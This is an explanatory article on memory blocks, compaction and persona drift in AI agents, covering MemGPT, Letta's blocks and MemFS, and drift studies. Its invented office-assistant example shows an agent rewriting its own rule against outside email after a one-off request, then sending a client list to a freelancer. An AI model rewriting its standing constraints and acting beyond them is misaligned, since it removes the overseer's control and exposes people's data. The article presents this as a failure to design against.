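# Memory blocks and structured state for keeping an AI agent's persona and instructions stable

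## How an agent's persona and instructions get lost

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email, a calendar or a file system. Most agents have a persona (a name, a tone and a way of behaving) and standing instructions, which are rules meant to hold for the whole session or longer rather than for one task. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent that has been behaving well will continue to do so only if the right text reaches the model again. Memory blocks are a technique for keeping the persona and instructions stable over long work. A memory block is a named, size-limited section of text that the software around the model stores outside the conversation history and inserts into the model's input at every call.

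### What the model receives at each call

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that what goes into an answer comes either from training, which ended before anyone set up the agent, or from the text in the current call. A particular office's rule about email isn't in the training data, so it has to be in the text of the call.

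The interfaces that programs use to call these models work the same way. OpenAI describes each request for text as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation history with every request. Developers may write the assistant's "earlier replies" themselves, and the model continues from them. Both companies can now store a conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, though Anthropic's feature is in beta and its threads expire five minutes after the last request. The model still has to process the whole conversation again each time, and OpenAI bills for every earlier input token in a chain of responses.

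The context window is the limit on how much text a model can read in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own answer toward this limit and gives a maximum of one million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The system prompt comes near the start of the context and contains the operator's description of what the agent is and how it should act. Most harnesses keep it unchanged throughout a session. The conversation history follows, made up of the user's messages, the model's replies, its tool calls and their results.

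A harness is the software that puts all this together, runs the tools and stores the agent's state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness matters at least as much to the persona as the LLM does, because it determines what the model sees.

A session is one continuous run with one history. A turn is a user's message and everything the agent does in response. One turn can take many model calls, because the harness sends each tool result back to the model with the rest of the context. The history ends when the session does. Anthropic notes that each session of Claude Code, its coding agent, begins with a fresh context window, so an instruction the user typed in an earlier session is lost unless someone wrote it down and the harness reads it back in.

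Long sessions fill the context window well before the work is done. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older conversation history with a shorter version, usually a summary. In the simplest form, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the history with the summary, and then sends the message. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes newer versions that can keep the latest turns word for word and summarise only the earlier ones.

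### Drift in behaviour, loss in the text

Researchers call the visible result persona drift, a measurable departure of the agent's behaviour from its assigned or default persona during a session. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term for a progressive divergence from the role assigned to the model, while *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it for movement away from the helpful Assistant character that models have by default. Any reported rate of drift therefore depends on the baseline. If an agent with an assigned gruff manner lapses into ordinary chatbot friendliness, it has drifted from its assigned persona but moved closer to its default one. Neither usage requires a belief that the model has a self. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) explicitly define drift as a change in the observable manner of the answers, compared with answers in matched reference contexts,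 and assume no persistent identity.

Drift is a fact about behaviour, and it leaves open what happened to the text that was supposed to govern the behaviour. There are three possibilities:

- **Weakened text:** the persona or instruction is still in the context, word for word, but has less effect on what the model does.
- **Dropped text:** the persona or instruction is no longer in the context.
- **Changed text:** something else now stands where the original wording stood.

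These can look identical to someone who reads only the conversation on the screen. Anyone who can read the request that the harness sends to the model can tell them apart by comparing it with what the operator wrote.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a real case of such a wrong guess. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent named Paul was running Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised version of OpenClaw, a harness for such agents. The harness woke the agent at intervals with an automatic "heartbeat" message that prompted it to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these messages, the user greeted the agent on the chat service Discord. The agent claimed it could not send messages there and referred to Paul as someone else.

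The first explanation was that repeated automatic exchanges had weakened the persona by displacing it. The source code of the gateway, the component that passed messages to the model, pointed to a different cause. The gateway added the persona to the system prompt on the command that started a session but left it out on the commands that resumed one, so every turn after the first ran without it. When Fraile Navarro logged the outgoing requests in a two-turn reconstruction, the system prompt fell from 44,654 characters in the first request to 27,478 in the second, a loss of about 17,000 characters of persona and instructions. The conversation still looked unbroken because all 21 messages of history remained. OpenClaw later made re-insertion on every turn the default and kept the old behaviour as a legacy mode.

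### An invented example: the office assistant

Suppose a small company sets up an AI office assistant with access to email and the calendar. The system prompt gives it a dry manner, with replies of a sentence or two and no pleasantries. On turn 3, the office manager adds a rule in the chat: "never email anyone outside the company".

On turn 10 she asks whether the meeting room is free on Thursday, and the assistant answers, "Until three." By turn 80 the history is full of friendly, talkative messages from the staff, pasted documents and long calendar listings. The assistant now answers much the same question with a greeting, a paragraph on the week's bookings and an offer of further help. This is a case of weakened text, because the system prompt itself has not changed.

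It is not fully settled why the same words have less influence as the context grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a general explanation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token can attend to every other, so a context of *n* tokens contains *n*² pairwise relations, and the model becomes less able to track them as *n* grows. Models have also had less training on long texts than on short ones. The resulting decline, which engineers call context rot, is gradual and affects a persona as it does any other text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a more specific hypothesis, that the system prompt loses relevance relative to the growing conversation around it. If the office assistant's persona takes up 50 tokens, for example, it makes up 1% of a 5,000-token context but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one. Its influence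 may not shrink in the same proportion, because developers train models to treat system-level instructions differently from ordinary messages. That training should offset some of the dilution, but how much has to be measured. Contradictions can also weaken an instruction. Anthropic warns that when two instructions in Claude Code's files conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

On turn 120, the office assistant's context is nearly full, so the harness compacts it. The summary is good by most standards. It records the order for new chairs, the Friday meeting that still needs a room and the supplier's latest quote, but it omits the rule from turn 3. On turn 131, a colleague asks the assistant to get the chairs confirmed, and it emails the furniture supplier. This is an example of dropped text, because the rule was no longer in the model's context when it sent the email.

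Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A prohibition is a good example of such a detail. For 117 turns nobody asked for an email to an outsider, so the rule never came up and a summary of the work was likely to omit it. Keeping the latest turns word for word would not have helped, because the rule came from one of the oldest. The manager had typed the rule into the chat, where it could be lost in the summary. It would have been safe in the system prompt, which was outside the history and already contained the agent's dry manner. According to Anthropic, compaction in Claude Code similarly replaces the conversation with a summary, while most of the content loaded at startup loads again automatically. Another remedy is pinning, in which the harness exempts a piece of text from compaction and reinserts it word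 for word afterwards.

### Where a memory block sits

After the email to the supplier, the office manager moves the persona and the rule into memory blocks. The idea goes back to the MemGPT research paper and the agent framework Letta. A block, as Letta defines it, consists of a label, a value (the text itself), a size limit and an optional description of what the block is for. At each request the harness builds the context afresh from its database, including whatever the blocks contain at that moment. Simplified, the office assistant's context on turn 141 looks like this:

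```
SYSTEM PROMPT          the operator's text, the same at every call
    You are the office assistant. You have email and a calendar.

MEMORY BLOCKS          stored separately, inserted at every call
    persona   (limit 2,000 characters)
        Dry and brief. One or two sentences. No pleasantries.
    rules     (limit 2,000 characters)
        Never email anyone outside the company.
    company   (limit 2,000 characters)
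        Office address: 14 Mill Lane.

CONVERSATION HISTORY   grows with every turn, shrinks at compaction
    [summary of turns 1 to 119]
    [turns 120 to 140, word for word]

NEW MESSAGE            turn 141
```

A persona block, labelled "persona", describes the agent's identity, tone and conduct. Some harnesses use a text file, called a persona file, for the same purpose. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* puts the blocks before the agent's prompt, while Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory* puts them inside the system prompt. In both designs, the blocks are separate from the conversation history, and compacting the history does not change them.

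Agents can also usually edit their memory blocks, unlike an ordinary system prompt. Letta makes blocks writable by default. Self-editing, in which the agent uses tools to change its own memory blocks or files, lets it record that a user prefers short answers or that a project has a new deadline. A block can instead be read-only, which means the agent can see it but the harness does not let the agent change it. In Cloudflare's version, the harness gives the agent no tool for editing a read-only block.

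The office manager leaves the default in place. On turn 165 she asks the assistant to send the year's figures to the company's outside accountant, just this once. It does, and then rewrites its rule to match: "Do not email anyone outside the company unless a colleague asks." On turn 200 an intern asks it to send the client list to a freelancer, and it does. This is an example of changed text, because the assistant followed the rule in its context, but it had rewritten that rule itself.

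Developers, scripts and other agents that share a memory block can also write to it. In Letta, setting a new value replaces the block's entire content, and when two processes write at once, the later write overwrites the earlier one. A careless edit can therefore delete a rule as easily as reword it. Any misstatement in the block then reappears at every call, whereas one in the conversation history eventually disappears when the history is summarized.

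### What the design can and cannot promise

A memory block guarantees only that its text is present at every call. This prevents the failure at turn 131, where the email rule was lost in a summary, without relying on the model to judge what is worth keeping. Blocks have size limits because they take up part of the context window on every call.

Even this promise depends on the harness. Paul's full persona was on disk, but the gateway left it out of the calls. Instructions that do reach the model can also be out of date. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads its project instruction file at the start of a session and delivers it right after the system prompt, but does not reread it from disk on each turn. An edit made mid-session may therefore not reach the model until the next compaction or session. A harness that rebuilds the context from stored blocks at every request avoids this delay.

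No arrangement of text guarantees that the model will follow it. On turn 80 the office assistant still had its persona in context but was chatty anyway, and putting the same sentences in a memory block might not have helped. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises developers who need to block an action to use a hook, a piece of code that runs before the tool does. Code could also enforce the email rule. An email tool that rejected every address outside the company would have stopped both messages, whatever the context contained, including the one to the accountant that the manager wanted sent. The dry manner has no comparable check, because tool calls don't show whether an answer is brief or gushing.

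Re-inserting the text also does not keep it accurate. If the company moves at turn 190 and nobody edits the block, every later call will include the old address.

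## MemGPT and Letta: persona and instructions in editable blocks

Memory blocks were first developed to work around limited context windows. In 2023 the standard version of GPT-4 could read 8,192 tokens in one call, or about 140 chat messages as estimated in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). An assistant meant to talk with the same person for months would exceed that limit early on.

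MemGPT borrows its solution from operating systems. When programs need more memory than a computer has, the operating system keeps the data in use in fast main memory, moves the rest to disk and fetches it back on demand. MemGPT treats the context window as the main memory and a database as the disk. Ordinary programs can ignore these transfers, but MemGPT introduced self-editing memory, in which the language model takes part in them by calling functions that save, search and rewrite text.

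### Inside and outside the context window

Each call to the model in MemGPT contains three sections. The first is the system instructions, which never change and explain the memory system and its functions. The second is the "working context", a fixed-size block that the model can change only through function calls. It is meant to hold key facts about the user and the persona the agent is adopting. The third is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of the messages that have already left it.

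Two stores lie outside the context window. Recall storage holds every past message. Archival storage holds texts of any length that the agent saves there. Text from either store enters the context window only after the model calls a search function and the harness adds the results to the queue.

The prompts in the paper's appendix call the section that is always in context "core memory", and the name remained in use. Letta's *Memory Blocks* describes two blocks in the original chat agent's core memory. The "human" block held information about the user, and the "persona" block held the agent's self-concept, personality traits and behavioural guidelines.

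### One full cycle

The paper gives example thresholds for managing the queue. With GPT-4's 8,192 tokens and the paper's average of 50 tokens per message, a cycle runs like this:

1. Messages accumulate until the context reaches 70% of the window, about 5,700 tokens. The harness then adds a warning to the queue that old messages will soon have to go.
2. The model reads the warning on its next call and can respond by saving something, for example by adding a line to the working context. The harness checks the function call, makes the edit and reports the result. If there is no room, it reports an error instead.
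3. At 100%, the harness removes about half a window's worth of messages, or roughly 80 of them. They stay in recall storage.
4. A new summary, made from the previous summary and the removed messages, goes to the head of the queue.
5. For the next call, the harness joins the instructions, the working context and the shortened queue into one text. The line that the model saved in step 2 is there word for word.

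The cycle protects whatever is in the block, but what gets in depends on the model. Suppose the office assistant ran on MemGPT and the manager typed her rule about outside email into the chat on turn 3. When the warning came, the model might or might not copy the rule into the working context, and nothing in the harness would check. If it did not, the rule would pass into a summary, and at the next overflow into a summary of that summary.

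The original message would still be in recall storage, but the agent would have to search for it, and a request to get some chairs confirmed gives it little reason to look for a rule about email. Searching was also unreliable. In the paper's document tests, MemGPT often stopped paging through results before it had seen them all. A developer can avoid these risks by writing the rule into the block before the first message.

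### What the conversation experiments measured

MemGPT's conversation results are outdated because the models date from 2023, but what the tests measured still matters because people cite the system as a way to keep agents consistent. Both conversation tests used Multi-Session Chat, a dataset in which human labellers each played one persona through five sessions of about a dozen messages.

The first test, deep memory retrieval, added a sixth session with a single question about the first five. A language model wrote the questions from the old chat logs; the example question in its prompt was about where two friends had lunch after surfing. The MemGPT agent could search the full history, while the same models without MemGPT received a lossy summary of the five sessions. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

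| Model | With a summary only | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These large gains mostly reflect the difference between searching a transcript and reading a summary of it, which has little to do with blocks. By the paper's estimate of message length, the five sessions came to about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4 could have read them whole, but no baseline in the comparison did. MemGPT also had instructions to give its best guess, while the baselines had instructions to reply "NO ANSWER" when they lacked information. A guess can score higher than "NO ANSWER", which is always wrong, so part of the gap may come from this difference in wording.

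The test did not measure whether the agent kept its own persona. The prompt used to write the test questions excluded any that the persona text could answer. The agent had a role to play, and its instructions told it never to admit to being an AI. Packer and colleagues could have tested for drift by counting breaches of that instruction over a long conversation, but they scored only how well the agent's answers matched the reference answers.

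In the second test, the agent wrote an opening message for a new session. Packer and colleagues scored its similarity to the dataset's persona labels, with a maximum score of 1. MemGPT with GPT-4 reached 0.868, against 0.800 for human-written openers. Unlike in the rest of this section, "persona" here means a list of facts about a speaker revealed in earlier sessions, so a high score means that the opener mentioned things the agent had learned. MemGPT's openers were also longer than the human ones and covered more of those facts. Packer and colleagues call the working context key to this result, but their table of scores includes no run without it.

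Both experiments tested recall of past conversations, including facts about the user, but not whether a persona block keeps an agent's manner consistent or keeps it following its standing instructions.

### The fields of a block

Letta, the agent platform that grew out of MemGPT, now lists the original MemGPT agent design as legacy but still uses its memory blocks. An early version of Letta's library came with two sections, human and persona, of 2,000 characters each. Developers can now create any number of blocks with any labels.

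Letta calls a block's description the main information the agent uses to decide how to read and write the block. If a developer labels a block "persona" and leaves the description empty, Letta fills in a default that tells the model the block stores details about its "current persona". That wording suggests to the model that the persona may change. A developer who wants a fixed persona can say so in the description, but the model may not comply. The label can also affect behaviour. Letta's documentation proposes adding a block called `emotional_state` and watching the agent start to use it.

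An independent review of the source code, titled *Letta* and last checked in May 2026, found that the software that runs the agent's tools enforces the read-only flag, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The model can also see which blocks are read-only, so it doesn't need to use a call to find out.

Several agents can share one block. The developer creates it once and uses its identifier to attach it to each agent, which puts the text in every agent's context. A company with five agents can then change its email rule for all of them with one update. But if the shared block is writable, any one of the agents can also change the rule for the others. The developer can detach the block from a single agent, but deleting it removes it from all of them.

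### The office assistant in three blocks

In the format that Letta documents, the office assistant's blocks would reach the model like this:

```
<memory_blocks>
<persona>
<description>How the assistant behaves and writes.</description>
<metadata>
- chars_current=53
- chars_limit=2000
</metadata>
<value>Dry and brief. One or two sentences. No pleasantries.</value>
</persona>
<rules>
<description>Standing instructions from the office manager.</description>
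<metadata>
- chars_current=39
- chars_limit=2000
</metadata>
<value>Never email anyone outside the company.</value>
</rules>
<company>
<description>Facts about the office that stay true for months.</description>
<metadata>
- chars_current=29
- chars_limit=2000
</metadata>
<value>Office address: 14 Mill Lane.</value>
</company>
</memory_blocks>
```

The three values total 121 characters, and the whole text, including tags, descriptions and counters, is about 660. At the MemGPT paper's estimate of five characters per token, that is about 130 tokens per call, but 150 to 200 is more realistic because tags and numbers usually break into shorter tokens. Three full blocks would take up about 1,300 tokens, which would have been 16% of GPT-4's window in 2023 but is 0.13% of a million-token window. The limits therefore matter less now for saving space than for keeping the blocks short enough to read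 and check.

Letta's *Base tools* lists the functions an agent uses to edit its blocks. These functions replace MemGPT's `core_memory_append` and `core_memory_replace`, which still work but are deprecated.

| Tool | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| `memory_insert` | Adds text at a given line | Line −1 means the end of the block |
| `memory_replace` | Swaps one passage for another, or deletes it | The old passage must match exactly and occur only once |
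| `memory_rethink` | Replaces the whole block | Meant for condensing and major reorganisation |

Say a colleague mentions that the meeting room seats eight. The assistant appends this to the company block:

```
memory_insert(label="company",
              new_str="Meeting room seats eight.",
              insert_line=-1)
```

The block grows from 29 characters to 55, counting the line break. At turn 190 the company moves, and someone tells the assistant:

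```
memory_replace(label="company",
               old_str="14 Mill Lane",
               new_str="3 Station Road")
```

The count rises to 57, and every later call contains the new address. If the assistant had typed "14 Mill lane", with a lowercase l, the tool would have returned an error and left the block unchanged. That check catches spelling mistakes but doesn't test whether the agent should be making the edit. On turn 165, the same tool would have let the assistant add "unless a colleague asks" to the email rule.

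After a year of such additions, the company block might hold 1,980 characters. Adding "Recycling goes out on Tuesday." and a line break would take 31 more, bringing the total to 2,011, which is 11 over the limit. The assistant could anticipate this from the character counters. If it tries the edit anyway, the MemGPT harness refuses it and returns the error to the model. The assistant could then cut at least 11 characters from the block, rewrite the whole block more concisely, or put the recycling day in archival memory.

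A poor choice about what to cut from the company block might lose the old fax number. The rules block contains prohibitions, and when space runs short, a rule that hasn't come up for months can look like the easiest thing to cut. Rewriting a whole block to save space also risks losing facts that nobody meant to remove.

### What an edit does to the cache

Editing a block also makes the next request slower and more expensive, because it interferes with prompt caching. With prompt caching, model providers can store the processed form of the start of a request and reuse it for the next one, but only up to the point where the text changes. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order as tool definitions, then system prompt, then messages, and a change at one level invalidates the cache for that level and everything after it. Letta puts memory blocks with the system prompt, ahead of the whole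 conversation, so editing a block also invalidates the cached conversation.

Suppose the office assistant's context consists of 2,000 tokens of tool definitions, 1,000 tokens of system prompt and blocks, and 37,000 tokens of conversation. On the price list in that documentation, written when Claude Opus 4.1 was the newest model it covered, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price and writing one to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price. Leaving aside the new message and the reply, the costs in normally priced tokens are:

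| Call | Read from cache | Written to cache | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| First call after the edit | 2,000 | 38,000 | 47,700 |
| Next call, no further edit | 40,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

The new address made the block two characters longer, but the next call cost about twelve times as much as usual, and the model had to process 38,000 tokens again before it could answer. The effect lasts for one call, so occasional edits are affordable. If an agent edited a block before every call, each call would cost 47,700, more than the 40,000 it would cost without caching.

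How much this matters depends on how often the agent calls the model. The cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. A coding agent that calls the model every few seconds loses a lot from each edit, but the cache of an office assistant that gets a message every half hour has usually expired already.

A developer can reduce the cost by putting text that rarely changes at the front and text that changes often after it. Anthropic orders requests this way in Claude Code. The persona and standing instructions should change least, so a design that keeps them stable also helps keep costs down.

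### Why let an agent edit itself?

Letta's main argument against making every block read-only to avoid these risks is that an agent should learn from its work. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) describes the company's aim since MemGPT as building agents that learn and evolve over time. An agent that can't record what a user tells it will either forget the information or keep asking for it.

Letta extends the argument to the persona. If an agent says it likes vanilla ice cream, it can write that into its persona block and give the same answer next month. Self-editing makes the agent more consistent in this case because the original persona didn't include a favourite flavour, and the model might otherwise pick a new one each time. The argument is good for details that the original persona leaves open, but weaker for traits the developer specified, because an edit can only keep or change those.

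Letta's own support agent, Ezra, uses both kinds of block. In *How does memory work in Letta?*, a thread on the company's forum, Ezra lists a read-only block called `persona_core`, set by a staff member, that holds its identity and purpose. More than a dozen other blocks cover topics such as common bugs and user behaviour, and Ezra has a tool to create, change and delete blocks. When a user in the thread complained about its habit of writing "not just X, it's Y", Ezra replied that it was updating its persona block to avoid the phrase. The user also pointed out another instance of the pattern further down. The thread doesn't show which block Ezra changed or whether the edit stopped the habit, and an agent's report that it edited its memory doesn't prove that it did. To find out, a developer would have to read the block and check the later answers.

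Letta advises making a block read-only when an agent needs the information in it but shouldn't be able to make destructive changes. Its examples are a shared block about an organisation and a block of company policies, such as protecting customer data. It gives the same advice for a block that an outside script also updates, so that edits aren't overwritten.

By that standard, the office assistant's rules block should have been read-only from the start. On turn 165 the assistant could still have sent the figures to the accountant, as the manager asked, but its attempt to add an exception would have failed. On turn 200 the original rule would still have applied to the intern's request. The company block should stay writable because it is meant to collect facts. Whether the persona block should be writable is a matter of judgement. Letta's examples leave it writable, but this office asked for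 a dry manner and has no reason to let the assistant change it. If staff want the assistant to remember how each of them likes answers presented, those notes could go in a separate block.

Letta's API reference marks the `read_only` field as deprecated, although the guide to memory blocks still recommends it. The field may therefore change, and a developer who relies on it should test that edits to a read-only block fail.

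### Background agents that rewrite the blocks

MemGPT had one agent talk to the user, use tools and manage its own memory. Letta came to see this as a weakness because memory edits during a conversation make the agent slower, the extra tools can make it less reliable, and memories added one at a time become disorganised. In April 2025, Letta introduced sleep-time agents, which work on memory in the background.

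Turning the feature on creates two agents. The primary agent talks to the user and can search past messages and archival memory, but it has no tools for editing its blocks. The sleep-time agent reads the new messages, decides what is worth keeping and rewrites the primary agent's blocks. Because no user is waiting for it, it can run on a slower, stronger model.

Letta's *Sleep-time agents* describes the feature as experimental, with a default of one run every five steps. More frequent runs use many tokens and bring diminishing returns. Runs that change a block also make caching less effective. If every run changed a block and each step were one model call, the office assistant's average would rise from 4,000 to about 12,700 normally priced tokens per call.

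The split has mixed effects on persona stability. A user can no longer talk the primary agent into rewriting its rules on the spot, because that agent has no tool for editing them. But the sleep-time agent reads the same conversation and manages the same blocks, including the persona block. On turn 165 it might read the request to email the accountant, infer that the rule has an exception, and write the exception into a block. The primary agent would then receive the changed rule on a later call.

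The sleep-time agent's behaviour depends on its own persona block. In *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, another thread on Letta's forum, a user complains that the default text often makes agents "kind of lazy". He quotes the version his own agent wrote, which asks for "extremely aggressive" memory management. Ezra's proposed replacements tell the agent to merge duplicates, compress long passages, infer preferences from behaviour and never skip an update because little happened. The user then asks for a note that the agent may update this persona as it learns what to save.

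That may be good advice for collecting facts about a user's projects, but it's bad advice for a block of prohibitions, which needs no edits in most weeks. A read-only flag should also stop a sleep-time agent, because the agent edits through tools that check the flag. A developer who wants a sleep-time agent that edits eagerly would do well to set the flag on the rules first.

### From blocks to version-controlled files

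Letta's newest memory system replaces the database of blocks with text files under version control in git. *Context Repositories*, Letta's announcement of the change, gives two main reasons. Agents can use ordinary file tools and scripts on their memory instead of a few special functions. Git also lets several background agents work on separate copies at once and then merge the results, whereas simultaneous edits to a block would overwrite one another.

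In this system, now called MemFS, a block's label becomes a file name, so the persona block becomes `persona.md`. Letta's *MemFS* explains that files at the top level of the memory directory go into the system prompt on every turn; older agents use a `system/` directory for this. The agent opens other files only when it needs them, using file names and index files to find them. Other harnesses, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, also keep personas and instructions in files.

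Letta's documentation isn't entirely consistent about which agents have moved to MemFS. The MemFS page says that all Letta agents use it, but Letta's comparison of its two developer kits lists "memory blocks only" for the older V1 kit. The comparison recommends the newer kit, which has MemFS, to new developers. An earlier version of the MemFS page also made an exception for agents that run on a Docker server.

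For an operator who wants a stable persona, the main gain is the edit history. Every edit to memory is saved as a commit, with a message describing the change. With the office assistant's rules in a file, the manager could see that "unless a colleague asks" appeared on turn 165, compare the two versions and restore the old wording. A plain block shows her only the current text. As the *Letta* code review points out, though, the history doesn't prove that an edit was faithful to the conversation behind it, and a stored statement need not point back to the messages that justified it.

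Two other changes make the persona less secure. The character limit remains from the old system but is now optional. Letta instead offers a command that reports how many tokens the always-loaded files take up, so the files can grow unnoticed until someone runs it. The agent also organises the directory itself and chooses which files load on every turn. While tidying up, it could move a file of rules into a subdirectory. The wording would stay the same but, unlike the text of a memory block, it would no longer reach the model unless the agent opened the file.

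Letta now calls the background agents' work "dreaming", and Letta's *Memory* lets developers start it after a set number of steps or whenever the harness compacts the conversation. The second option resembles MemGPT's old warning, because a full context again triggers an attempt to save what matters. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* adds an optional review, in which the main agent checks and revises the proposed updates in a second background conversation before they take effect. The review doesn't require the user's approval. The office manager could still find the weakened email rule in the history and undo it, but unless she looked between turns 165 and 200, the client list would already have gone to the freelancer.

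## Long dialogues in which the persona prompt stays in view

Read-only flags and edit histories protect the wording of a block, but the office assistant was chatty by turn 80 even though its persona text was intact. Researchers have reproduced this kind of drift in experiments where the persona text stays in the context throughout and is never replaced by a summary. Their results apply to memory blocks too, because an unedited block, like an unchanged system prompt, gives the model the same words in the same place at every call.

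### Two chatbots and a probe question

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might be "Always reply in French" and the other an instruction to respond with lots of joy. Afterwards, for each round, they replaced the partner's message with a probe question, such as what a tourist does in London, and had the first copy answer it. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with a few lines of Python. For the French prompt, this stability score was a language detector's probability that the answer was in French.

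The benchmark has 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and remembered facts. A program scores the answers, so no human or model has to judge them, but the benchmark can only include behaviour that a program can check.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its stability still dropped by 10%.

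They also asked the first copy the partner's probe question. Its answers came to fit the partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. It had read only the messages the partner wrote under that prompt, and it gradually took on their style. The office assistant was in a similar position after 80 turns of friendly messages from the staff. But imitation is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues repeated the main test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions did not account for the drift.

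### Attention decay and split-softmax

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. For each new token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They use π for the total weight on the system prompt's tokens, which shows how much that head draws on the prompt.

In the measurements, π, the share of a head's attention that goes to the prompt, stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues call this attention decay. If the head spread its attention evenly, π would equal the prompt's share of the text and would shrink smoothly with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

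They offer a mathematical account of the pattern for a simplified transformer. Suppose the model's internal representations of the system prompt's tokens all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. Under certain assumptions about the model's weights, every token the model then generates stays close to that cone, which would explain the level stretches. A user's messages can point elsewhere and widen the cone, making the prompt's original region a smaller part of the whole, which would explain the drops. The theory is only suggestive. One result guarantees that randomly chosen user tokens will eventually fill the whole space, but for LLaMA2-70B that guarantee starts at about 33,000 tokens, far more than eight rounds of chat contain.

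The direct evidence is also limited. The main plot shows a single attention head in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the drift test, over 12 conversations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. To test the connection, they changed the attention weights themselves, using a method called split-softmax:

```
tokens in the system prompt:  new weight = old weight × π^k / π
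all other tokens:             new weight = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)
```

The exponent *k*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At *k* = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values shift more attention to the prompt. Suppose the prompt receives 4% of a head's attention and *k* is 0.5. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the prompt's share rises to 20%. Each prompt token's weight increases fivefold, and every other token's weight falls by about a sixth to keep the total at 1. The method needs no retraining.

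Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-70B-chat. One repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. Stronger settings of all three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the fair comparison was between settings that lowered it equally. At those settings, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the alternatives did, although in one comparison it was better early in the conversation and repetition was better later. Guidance worked very well in the first round and then became less effective. This part of the study used only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs.

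The success of split-softmax fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, since increasing the prompt's influence might help regardless of what had weakened it. An operator who uses a model through a company's interface can't change its attention weights but can repeat the prompt. Repetition uses some of the context window, which is a minor drawback with today's larger windows.

The format of the history also matters. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied conversations between two models, in which a model can easily lose track of who said what. Their method stores each message with its true speaker and relabels the history for each model, so that its own messages are labeled "self" and the other's "partner". The persona descriptions and the models stayed the same. At intervals, they asked about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations and measured how far the answers had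 moved from those given before the conversation began.

Relabelling reduced this drift in GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. The largest reduction was 0.75 standard deviations, in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions. How closely an agent keeps to the same persona text can therefore depend on how the harness presents the conversation. This matters most for agents that talk to other agents. An office assistant whose harness already separates its own replies from the staff's messages would benefit less from relabelling.

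### When to remind the model, and what to say

The models in Li and colleagues' test are several generations old. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found strong drift in four 2026 models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

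After every four turns, the same four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total between 0 and 54. They saw only the latest four turns, not the persona. A falling total meant that the student was showing fewer of the symptoms in its description.

The experiment tested reminders on two schedules. The static schedule sent one after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The adaptive schedule could send one after any rating from the second to the sixth, but only if the total had moved more than about 4.3 points from that conversation's first rating. The reminders also varied in content. A short reminder was an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt, while a reinjection repeated the full persona word for word. For behaviour-specific instructions, a separate monitoring model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote two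 to four sentences on what to correct. The researchers tested these instructions only with adaptive timing.

| Condition | First rating (mean) | Last rating (mean) | Reduction in rate of decline after the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Static, short reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Static, full persona | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Adaptive, short reminder | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
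| Adaptive, full persona | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Adaptive, behaviour-specific | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The first row matters most for memory blocks because these models had the complete persona in the system prompt at every call, as they would with a read-only persona block, and still lost almost three quarters of their score. Some of the fall may be natural, since a student who has already described a lost homework sheet has little reason to mention it again. But that would affect every row about equally, and all five kinds of reminder slowed the decline.

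Adaptive timing brought no overall advantage over the static schedule (p = 0.77 after correction for multiple tests). It also used more reminders, typically five short reminders or four full personas, while the static schedule always sent three. Adaptive timing may not have helped because the system has to wait for drift before it can react. The result applies to this particular trigger, and a better-tuned one might do more.

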